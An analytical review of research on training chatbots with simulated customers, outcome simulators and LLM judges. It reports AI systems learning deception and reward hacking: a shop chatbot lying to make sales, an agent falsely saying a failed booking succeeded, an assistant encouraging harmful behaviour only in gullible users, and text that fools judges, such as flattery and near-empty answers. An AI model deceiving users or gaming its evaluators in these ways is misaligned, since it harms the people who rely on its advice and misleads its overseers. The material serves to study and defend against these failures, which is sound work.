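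Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot can't manipulate the prediction for a given purchase, but it can still gain by steering customers toward purchases that the simulator overrates. So it isn't enough for the prediction to be independent of the chatbot's words. The simulator's errors must also be small, or about equal for every decision the customer might make.

Blinding still helps, because no choice of words can raise the 0.4 any further. With three products, each shop allows only four decisions, so a developer who has the product table can check all four predictions but could not check every possible wording of a chatbot's messages.

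The simulated customer can also misjudge how people respond to advice. For example, a long reply might mention in its ninth sentence that a television's resolution is unknown. A language model simulating the customer may notice this every time and decline to buy. If 40% of real people miss the sentence and buy an unsuitable set, the reply is worth −0.4 on average to real customers but 0 in the simulation. Training would then not penalise placing bad news where people are likely to miss it, and would favour doing so if the evaluator happened to prefer long replies. Blinding the outcome simulator would not prevent this, because the error occurs earlier, when the simulated customer decides whether to buy.

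Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with people on ten scenarios from the training set. For each scenario, 30 participants talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop they preferred. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched 95% of the human actions and the preferred shop in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. Liang and colleagues also took the majority vote in each scenario as the human preference, which would miss the problem in the example, where 60% of people read the reply correctly.

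### The predicted outcome

It is harder to tell whether the simulator in the experiments was blinded to the conversation. Liang and colleagues say that a developer can leave the conversation out. Their appendix includes prompts for the customer's decision, the satisfaction rating and the comparison of two shops, but none for predicting the outcome.

The description of this step also changed between versions of the paper. In the method section of the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues write that after the decision "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome", while in the introduction they describe an AI world model that simulates outcomes. The June 2025 version attributes the same partial-hindsight figures to outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model.

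A blinded simulator still needs a source of facts. Suppose it has neither the conversation nor the product table, and 30% of televisions in the artificial shops have 8K resolution. A well-calibrated simulator would give every purchase a 30% chance of success and a value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An honest recommendation of an 8K set would get the same −0.4 as a lie about a 4K set, so training would teach the chatbot to discourage purchases, including good ones.

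If the simulator has the product table, it can look up whether a television meets the requirement. Its errors should then be rare, and the independence condition should be easy to meet. But the experiment would provide little evidence about simulators with substantial errors, because its feedback would be close to the truth.

Without a product table, the conversation may be the best source of information about the product. Adding the conversation to the prompt lets the simulator distinguish honest good news from a guess, but also exposes the simulator to false claims. In the earlier example, the developer chooses between a simulator that values every purchase at −0.4 because it lacks the conversation and one that has the conversation but an unknown $q$.

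### The final rating

The evaluator in RLHS reads the conversation as well as the simulated result, because the same purchase can follow from clear advice or from an unhelpful exchange, and the developer wants to reward the clear advice. But letting the evaluator read the conversation gives the chatbot another way to affect the score.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the weight that the evaluator gives to the result. Suppose a rating is $w$ times the predicted outcome plus $1-w$ times the impression left by the conversation. A pleasing lie leaves an impression of 1, and an honest "nothing here fits" leaves an impression of 0. If the simulator correctly predicts −1 for the purchase, the lie scores

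$$-w + (1-w) = 1 - 2w,$$

so it beats honesty whenever the result carries less than half the weight.

The problems can also combine. If the simulator reads the conversation and treats the lie as true with probability $q$, the lie scores $w(2q-1) + (1-w) = 1 - 2w(1-q)$. With $w = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, that is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, just above honesty. Neither value alone would make lying score higher than honesty, since the result carries most of the weight and the simulator usually predicts correctly. A developer who tested the simulator and the evaluator separately could therefore find both acceptable and still train a chatbot to lie.

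The prompts that Liang and colleagues print give some protection against this. The description of the lowest rating on their five-point satisfaction scale mentions misleading or incorrect information, so an evaluator that is shown a failed purchase has a reason to rate the chatbot lower. Their main comparison prompt contains the customer's requirement, the prices and the conversations with both shops, along with the question of which shop gave better service. The printed prompt has no field for the result of the purchase, so it fits the immediate-feedback condition. The hindsight condition must have added the result in some way.

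Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, where the evaluator receives limited information about the results, as it usually would in practice, from oracle hindsight, where it receives complete information. In one of their failure cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, and the product table doesn't specify the racks of a third, at $584. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81.

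Partial hindsight gives the chatbot little reason to mention the cheaper model. The customer learns that the racks adjust, which is true, and is satisfied. Liang and colleagues trace the failure to the missing observations about the other products, and they warn that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them. The failure can occur even if every prediction is correct. The missing observations would also let a chatbot falsely tell a customer that nothing was suitable without being penalized, because a customer who buys nothing has no purchase to be disappointed by.

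### Results in the artificial shop

Liang and colleagues compared hindsight feedback with immediate feedback using several training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the chatbot on newly generated replies, which a reward model scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO fit the chatbot directly to a fixed set of comparisons. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from the five-point scale to a range of −1 to 1.

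| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, 70B simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
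| SimPO | Immediate | 0.94 | −0.49 |
| SimPO | Partial hindsight | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Training on immediate feedback led to an average true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero on the utility scale, and it scores −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Almost all of them were delighted with the service at the time. During training, the ratings rose steadily as true utility fell.

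Partial hindsight made average utility positive with every method. The average stayed below 1 partly because some shops stock nothing suitable, so even perfect advice earns 0 there. Oracle hindsight raised utility slightly further and lowered the ratings. This fits the dishwasher example, since a customer with more information is less likely to be content with a mediocre purchase.

With immediate feedback, PPO produced significantly lower utility than DPO (−0.71 versus −0.51). PPO keeps generating new replies and adjusting them to score higher, so it can move further toward whatever raises the ratings. With partial hindsight, both methods reached 0.18, which suggests that hindsight removed most of what PPO had been exploiting, at least over this length of training.

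The run most relevant to simulator errors used the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the simulator. This model has a tenth as many parameters as the main simulator and presumably makes more mistakes. Utility dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12, so about 93% of the improvement over immediate feedback remained. The rating rose as utility fell, as it would under mild exploitation, but a single comparison can't distinguish exploitation from the effect of noisier feedback.

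This run suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be highly accurate for the shop, but it doesn't isolate the independence condition. A direct test would train two chatbots with the same simulator, include the chatbot's claims in the simulator's prompt for only one of them, and compare their true utility. If the argument is right, the chatbot whose claims were included should learn to make more false ones, especially in shops with nothing suitable to sell.

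Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as language models do, because a better simulator gives the evaluator better-grounded outcomes. The comparison between the two simulators supports this. But a stronger simulator will often be paired with a stronger chatbot, which may find errors in the simulator that Llama-2-7B would not. In these experiments, the chatbot was always smaller than the simulator or equal to it.

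The training procedure also limited exploitation. Because the comparisons came from conversations collected in advance, the simulator never graded the habits the chatbot developed later. If a misleading phrase was rare in those conversations, a simulator error about it would hardly have affected training. The good results therefore don't carry over to a design in which the simulator grades fresh outputs throughout training.

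The optimization was also fairly light. Liang and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights, and each run took one or two days on a single graphics processor. Utility under hindsight rose throughout training. In a longer run, it might have kept rising or shown the later decline that is possible in theory.

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping-trained chatbots on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from language models. They used a version with one true and one false answer to each question. Chatbots trained with hindsight did better than the original models, and those trained with immediate feedback did worse. This makes it less likely that the chatbots trained with hindsight had merely learned a trick specific to the shop, such as advising against every purchase.

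In the published version (*Findings of ACL 2026*), Liang and colleagues report that RLHS also improved on RLHF in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They use two more benchmarks besides TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TrustLLM, and again find that the benefit carries over to tasks outside the training data. In all three kinds of advice, a person relies on an assistant to choose among options, so the new results add more variety in subject than in kind of consequence.

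### The study with 200 people

The utility figures above all came from simulated customers, so Liang and colleagues also tested two of the chatbots on people. They recruited 200 participants online for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

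Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, or move on to a decision. The chatbot's answers had been generated in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

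| Chatbot's training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

At the end of the conversation, buyers reported almost identical satisfaction with the two chatbots. Once they knew the result, their rating of the chatbot trained with immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the other barely changed. The differences in later rating, utility and regret were all significant at the study's threshold of 0.001. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false statements was 80% for the chatbot trained with immediate feedback and zero for the other.

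This is good evidence that what the chatbots learned from simulated customers carried over to people, since a policy that merely exploited peculiarities of the simulated customer would not be expected to do well with them. However, the study's 200 participants reacted to a fairly small sample of chatbot behaviour, because everyone in a given scenario and condition saw the same prepared answers. Participants also couldn't question the chatbot freely or challenge a doubtful claim.

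Participants also didn't take a television home. They typically finished in about five minutes, and the outcome they saw was a message based on the product table. The study therefore used real customers instead of simulated ones, but the consequences were still artificial, so it can't show whether a simulator would have predicted how people feel about a purchase after a month of use.

### Advice that the simulator has to read

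In the shop, what the chatbot said can easily be separated from what the customer did. A simulator can predict the result of buying television A without information about why the customer chose it. Much of the advice people want from an assistant can't be separated this way. If someone asks for a plan to train for a marathon or pay off a debt, the decision is to follow the plan, and the result depends on what the plan contains. A simulator given only "the runner followed the plan" would have to make the same prediction for a sensible plan and a dangerous one.

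A partial remedy is to give the simulator a summary of the steps that leaves out the assistant's claims about them. The summary would include the 60 kilometres the runner covered in the first week, but not the assistant's claim that the schedule was safe and scientifically proven. If another language model writes the summary, however, its input includes the original wording, and it could still repeat a favourable description.

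Even if the summary is perfect, the assistant still chooses the steps. In the earlier formula, $e(a)$ is the simulator's error about decision $a$. The shop has four possible decisions, and a developer can check the prediction for each one. But a plan can combine steps in practically unlimited ways, and the policy can search for combinations that the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator overestimates the benefits of a certain supplement, training would favour plans that include it. Hiding the assistant's sales talk would not prevent this, because the error concerns the supplement itself.

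The same outcome can also be worth more to one person than to another, depending on their preferences, expertise and tolerance for risk, which Liang and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Each of their artificial customers has a stated requirement, so it is clear whether a purchase succeeded. A runner who finishes the marathon slowly but uninjured, however, may be delighted or disappointed. To predict which, the simulator needs information about the runner, and that information may come from a conversation that the assistant helped to shape.

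## How wording alone changes the outcome a model predicts

When a simulator reads an assistant's advice, the wording can affect the prediction. A paired test measures this effect without training a policy. The tester writes one piece of advice in two ways that recommend the same action, then compares what the simulator predicts for each. The same method can estimate quantities such as $q$, the chance in the earlier shop example that the simulator treats a false claim as true.

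Changing only the wording is hard. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticises research on language models for confusing framing, which leaves the facts unchanged, with persuasion and with changes to the facts. Some of the studies below have this problem, and many tested judges, which rate an answer, rather than models that predict what happens after someone acts on it.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey features that training tends to amplify, such as length, formatting, deference and an authoritative tone. They argue that policies drift towards these features because they are easier to produce than a better answer. Five kinds of wording seem most relevant to a simulator.

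| Kind of wording | Example | Models tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claims taken as facts | Calling a television an 8K set without evidence | Models that estimate probabilities |
| Reassurance and confidence | Saying that a plan suits the reader perfectly | Outcome predictors, but the tests also changed the facts |
| Detail that looks like competence | Adding a technical justification to a bad recommendation | Mainly judges |
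| Vagueness | Praising the picture without giving a resolution | Judges only, in an extreme form |
| Text addressed to the evaluator | Complimenting the grader | Judges only |

### Claims taken as facts

A language model continues a text to fit what came before, and in most documents a detail stated early remains true. If a chatbot calls a television an 8K set, the most natural continuation is one in which the television really is 8K. A good simulator would give the claim less weight, because the chatbot might be wrong.

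Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much models discount second-hand information. Each test item described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. An added sentence then made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely. The prompt presented the added sentence either as something the reader had learned or as something that "someone said".

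When the sentence was presented as fact, it shifted estimates in the expected direction in all 15 model configurations, by averages of 16 to 29 points. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the shift by 2 to 9 points in 13 configurations and did not clearly reduce it in the other two. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, so almost four-fifths of the effect remained.

These results don't prove that the models gave the speakers' claims too much weight, because the data contain no correct probabilities for comparison and a stranger describing a scene is usually right. Claims from a chatbot that earns reward from a sale deserve less trust, but Jhang did not test speakers with something to gain.

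Numbers may be especially easy to exploit. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success in business, health and everyday scenarios. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model answered with that number. Repeating the number is sensible if it is reliable, but an assistant could invent a success rate for its own plan, and a simulator that copied it would reward the assistant for inventing it.

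*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news to a prompt sometimes made models' forecasts of real events less accurate, partly because the models relied too heavily on rumours.

### Reassurance and a favourable slant

Confident, encouraging advice resembles the start of a success story, so a text predictor may be more likely to continue it with a good outcome. There is little direct evidence that tone alone has this effect. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable sentence to each scenario, two models' estimates rose by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. But these sentences contained new information. For instance, learning that a company's founder had ten years of experience should raise the estimate somewhat.

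Cho and Koshiyama's main result concerns the wording of the question. They asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but for 14 of the 16 models they added up to more, by 4 to 17 points on average. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, although a model that overestimates failure would produce the same excess. The result shows that asking whether a customer will be satisfied can give a more favorable prediction than asking whether they will be disappointed. The developer chooses the question, so a policy can't exploit this directly.

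The study closest to outcome prediction comes from medicine. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 22 language models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely a treatment was to benefit patients. The models read summaries of 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Each trial had an original summary that put a favourable slant, or spin, on the results, and a neutral version written for an earlier study. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the versions with spin. For human experts in the earlier study, the difference was 0.71 points.

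Part of this gap reflects information rather than tone, because the neutral versions restored some results that the originals had left out and stated outright that the treatment was not more effective. Still, the gap shrank to 1.14 when the prompt included an instruction to check for spin before giving a rating, so the original gap was not just a correct response to the missing results. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now.

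Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite the summaries in plain language. Three evaluator models then rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the rewrite came from a version with spin. A summary written by another language model can therefore pass a favourable slant on to the simulator.

Studies that describe outcomes as either gains or losses come closer to changing only the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In one version of the task, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains lowered the probability that the model assigned to the gamble by 10.7 points on average. The model still chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses. A test that recorded only choices would have missed this effect, but the effect would change a reward calculated from the probabilities.

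Some models are more sensitive to this kind of wording than others. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to two, three or four cards containing more information before choosing. Wording still affected the choice in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The effect stayed within 10 points in two combinations, and the other six were inconclusive. The paper also cites an earlier finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses.

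### Detail that looks like competence

In ordinary text, people who explain a recommendation in detail often know the subject. A model that has learned this association may predict a good result from any well-explained advice.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested a similar effect on 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. Without one, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A plain justification reduced this to 29.7%, and deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect (29.9%). Generic filler did not have this effect, and an explanation taken from a different question made the judges reject more answers, so the explanation had to support the particular answer.

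Explanations also made the judges accept more correct answers. On average, the judges became more willing to accept answers, but their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. If only some answers in a group came with an explanation, training would therefore favour explanations even if they added nothing.

Knowing the correct answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. They answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly by themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. In the main test, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the general pattern and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Explanations had a larger effect when they were joined with the answer in one continuous reply, as an assistant would normally write.

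### Vague answers and appeals to the evaluator

Vague claims could raise predicted satisfaction because they give a simulated customer nothing specific to be disappointed about. If the chatbot promises only a lovely picture, the television will almost certainly match the description. None of these studies tested the effect of vagueness on an outcome predictor.

The nearest evidence comes from an extreme case. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on nearly empty responses, such as a lone symbol or a phrase that normally introduces a solution, and the judges often marked them correct. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports false-positive rates as high as 80 to 90% for this attack, across models that included GPT-4o and Claude 4. Generic filler did not help in the image study, perhaps because it accompanied a definite wrong answer that the judge could check,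 whereas the empty responses contained no answer. Training a judge on suitably altered data greatly reduced false positives on empty responses, at least for the kinds of text that the researchers had identified.

A policy could also address the evaluator directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect mathematics solutions and had 14 judges score them from 0 to 5. They give detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations. The average score rose in 23 combinations when the added text stressed the effort behind the solution, in 22 when it referred to the judge's supposed earlier verdicts, in 18 when it claimed expert approval, in 16 when it flattered the judge, and in only 7 when it pleaded for sympathy.

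Most of the increases were small. The strongest technique, the appeal to earlier verdicts, raised scores by an average of 3.6%, counting only the combinations in which the score rose. One judge's average score, for example, rose from 3.48 to 3.59. An appeal to the grader also has no obvious role when a model is only writing what happens to a customer. The risk is greater when the same model both predicts the outcome and rates the assistant.

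### Predictors trained on real results

Two studies of research ideas found much less sensitivity to wording. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known experimental results. With a literature search, the model picked the better idea in 77% of new pairs. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely changed its accuracy.

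Wen and colleagues also tested for 289 possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more complex ideas. On average, the model was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% when it did not. They consider 255 of the features harmless because accuracy was at least 62% when the winning idea lacked them. A policy might still be able to exploit the 13-point gap, but the tests compared different ideas instead of rewording the same one, so the features may not have caused it.

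In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on known results. Paraphrasing the winning idea in each test pair barely changed the models' accuracy.

Training on real results probably helps, because it penalises a model for relying on wording that doesn't predict success. But in both studies a language model first condensed each idea into a plain description without its results, which would have removed much of the promotional wording. Tests with neutral paraphrases also provide little evidence about wording that a policy has learned because it scores well.

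### A paired test with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding reassurance to debt advice changes a simulator's predictions. The numbers in this example are invented. The plain version of the advice tells a reader to put $300 a month towards the credit card with the highest interest rate and pay the minimum on the others. The reassuring version recommends the same payments but adds that the plan is excellent and that the reader will manage it easily.

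The simulator produces many rollouts of the following year for each version. A program reads the final balance and records whether the reader has paid off the first card, so the tone of the advice can affect the rollouts but not how they are scored. Suppose the reader pays off the card in 60% of the rollouts with the plain version and 65% with the reassuring one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

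$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60 \cdot 0.40 + 0.65 \cdot 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

rollouts per version. With only 200 per version, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −4.5 to +14.5 points, too wide to show whether reassurance helps.

Even 1,470 rollouts would establish the effect of reassurance for only one plan. To draw a conclusion about debt advice in general, the developer needs to test many plans, each in both versions. If the effect varies between plans with a standard deviation of 10 points, the requirements are roughly as follows.

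| Rollouts per version of each plan | Plans needed | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 178 | 3,560 |
| 50 | 61 | 6,100 |

A third version of each plan, with neutral sentences of the same length, would show whether the difference comes from reassurance or just from more text.

The test still can't show that the simulator is wrong, because encouragement may help real people stick to a plan. If it raises their success rate from 60% to 62%, only three points of the simulator's five-point difference are error. Detecting that real two-point effect would take about 9,300 people per version. It is easier to begin with outcomes that wording cannot change, such as whether a particular television has 8K resolution, because any difference in those predictions is an error.

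### Why sensitivity does not guarantee exploitation

A policy could learn to exploit a five-point difference, but it may never do so if it rarely writes reassuring answers before training, especially if better advice would raise the score by more.

A negative result is also weak reassurance, because the test covers only the wordings that someone thought to try. Cai and colleagues compared 41 persuasion techniques and found that the most effective ones differed widely between judges. How persuasive an explanation sounded did not correlate with how much it misled them. A developer's sense of what sounds manipulative is therefore a poor guide to which wordings to test. Training doesn't depend on that sense, because it reinforces whatever scores well. When Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model against a judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the model's replies became long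 and overly accommodating.

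## Training against simulated users

A paired test shows how a simulator responds to a particular wording, but only a training run shows whether a policy will find and exploit a weakness. Several groups have trained assistants in conversation with a language model that plays the user. If this simulator also rates the assistant, it can reward bad answers. Even when a program scores the assistant, the simulator can inflate the score by giving information that a real person would not have offered.

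The training score can rise because the policy is learning to help users or because it is exploiting errors in the simulated user, so a second measurement with a different user is needed to distinguish them. Real people would be the best choice, but of the training studies below, only the one by Suh and colleagues tested its assistants on real people.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, using only simulated approval as the reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations became positive and negative examples for Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes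 approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less so. Each round used new conversations with the latest policy, so the policy could build on whatever had earned approval in the previous round.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user saw only the chat, and simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip was a bad idea.

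Another setting simulated the consequences of a user's decision. A user who was unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked the assistant for advice, made a decision and then continued the conversation. Users who chose the harmful action had a good simulated experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more simulated users went ahead. The policy gained by steering users towards an outcome that the simulator overrated, as happened with the blinded simulator that overrated expensive televisions. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. They built the error into the simulation, so the run shows what a policy can learn from such an error but not how often ordinary simulators contain one.

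The best-known result in "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" concerns simulated users who were tempted by substance abuse, violence or theft and talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist. Some users were gullible or dependent on the assistant and rated it highly when it encouraged these behaviours. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest sound advice. It did so even when the users' descriptions did not say they were gullible, so it must have picked up other cues.

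Even a small minority of gullible users can lead training to favour an assistant that treats them differently. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by encouraging only the gullible users. Training therefore favours the selective assistant, but its average rating is only 0.04 above sound advice for everyone, which a developer could easily mistake for a slight general improvement.

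Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the change. When 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the trained assistant's scores did not differ from the original model's. The benchmarks did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to talk users out of booking. When the researchers let a trained assistant reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so reading its reasoning would not have plainly revealed the strategy.

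Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues did not test any assistant on real users, because repeated rounds of deployment would have been costly and ethically questionable.

### A simulated user that is too predictable

In the later studies described here, the simulated user's approval is no longer the whole reward. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that look up and change records in a database. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so pleasing the user earns no reward by itself. But the agent still depends on the user for instructions and answers to its questions.

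Zeng and colleagues suspected that an agent could learn phrases that draw extra hints from a particular simulator. To test this, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. At temperature $T$, the probability of each possible next word is proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at a temperature of 1. If a simulator at a temperature of 1 is 60% likely to begin a helpful reply and 40% likely to begin an unhelpful one, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds of a helpful reply from 1.5 to $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, a probability of about 98%. The agent can then rely on what was only a slight tendency in the simulator.

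The agent trained at a temperature of 0.1 earned higher rewards during training, and reached them sooner, than the agent trained at 1.0. Its scores stayed high throughout training with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test user, but with GPT-4.1 they rose and then declined. On retail tasks, they peaked after roughly 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The scores of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook those of the agent trained at 0.1. A higher temperature had also helped in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom.

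This is fairly good evidence that the policy improved on its simulator while getting worse elsewhere, but the reason is less clear. The agent may have learned to extract hints, as Zeng and colleagues suspect, or it may have had too little practice with users who phrase things differently. Tracking how often the simulated user gives away information during training would help separate these explanations. More varied users should solve the problem if the agent only lacked practice. But if it exploits a tendency that many language models share, raising the temperature will only make the exploit less reliable, and it may also work on GPT-4.1.

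The choice of test user also matters for the paper's main result. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of retail, airline and telecom tasks, from 62.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and this test, so any habit that works only on DeepSeek-V3.2 would have raised the score. The main training runs used a temperature of 1.0, which reduces this concern, but they set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the agent close to its starting point.

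### Role-playing simulators, fine-tuned simulators and real people

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as a human user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on human messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

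They then paired every trained assistant with every simulator. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. The last simulator was trained on more recent conversations, and none of the assistants had been trained with it.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
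| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player improved by 20 points with its own simulator and by 12 with each of the other simulators. Judged by these scores alone, about three fifths of the gain was real. But when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

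So the role-player did not make the assistant worse, but most or all of the large gain in simulation disappeared with real people. Tests with other simulators did not reveal this, although they ranked the two trained assistants correctly. One likely reason is that every row of the table used the same judges. An assistant that had learned to please those judges would keep some of its advantage whoever played the user, which is closer to reward-model overoptimization than to exploiting the simulated user. With different judges, on the WildBench benchmark, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the original in only 55.4% of comparisons. However, the judges can't explain the whole pattern, because people preferred one of the trained assistants even though both had the same judges.

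Participants' comments fit the idea that the role-player had been too easy for the assistant to satisfy. They liked the assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure but often found it stiff and full of bullet points. A role-player tends to write clear, cooperative messages, so an assistant can score well without having to infer what the user wants. The gap between assistants grew over the conversation with the fine-tuned simulator, which withholds information and is often ambiguous, but stayed flat with a role-player.

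The study's format may have hidden part of this effect. At each turn, participants chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. An assistant's rejected replies therefore dropped out of the conversation, whereas in normal use they would have stayed in it.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. On WildBench, starting each conversation with a real person's opening message raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55.4% to 59.9%, and assigning the role-player personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. Moving the persona version to a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave 63.3%, which was not a significant improvement. However, increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained against it from 67.9% to 75.0%.

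This complicates Liang and colleagues' expectation that training on simulated hindsight will improve as language models do, because a more capable model may write more fluent messages without behaving more like a person. The WildBench comparison is somewhat biased towards the fine-tuned simulator, since the benchmark's conversations and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The study with people does not have that bias, and the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was smaller there but still clear.

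### Why the simulator's error grows during training

Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must remain realistic as the assistant changes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound that shows why this is difficult. For a policy $\pi$ and a conversation of $H$ turns, they prove that

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

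where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of one turn's reward. The error $\delta_i$ compares the real and simulated users at turn $i$. For each possible reply, it takes the difference between the two probabilities, and it adds up these differences. The result lies between 0 and 2, twice the total variation distance used earlier.

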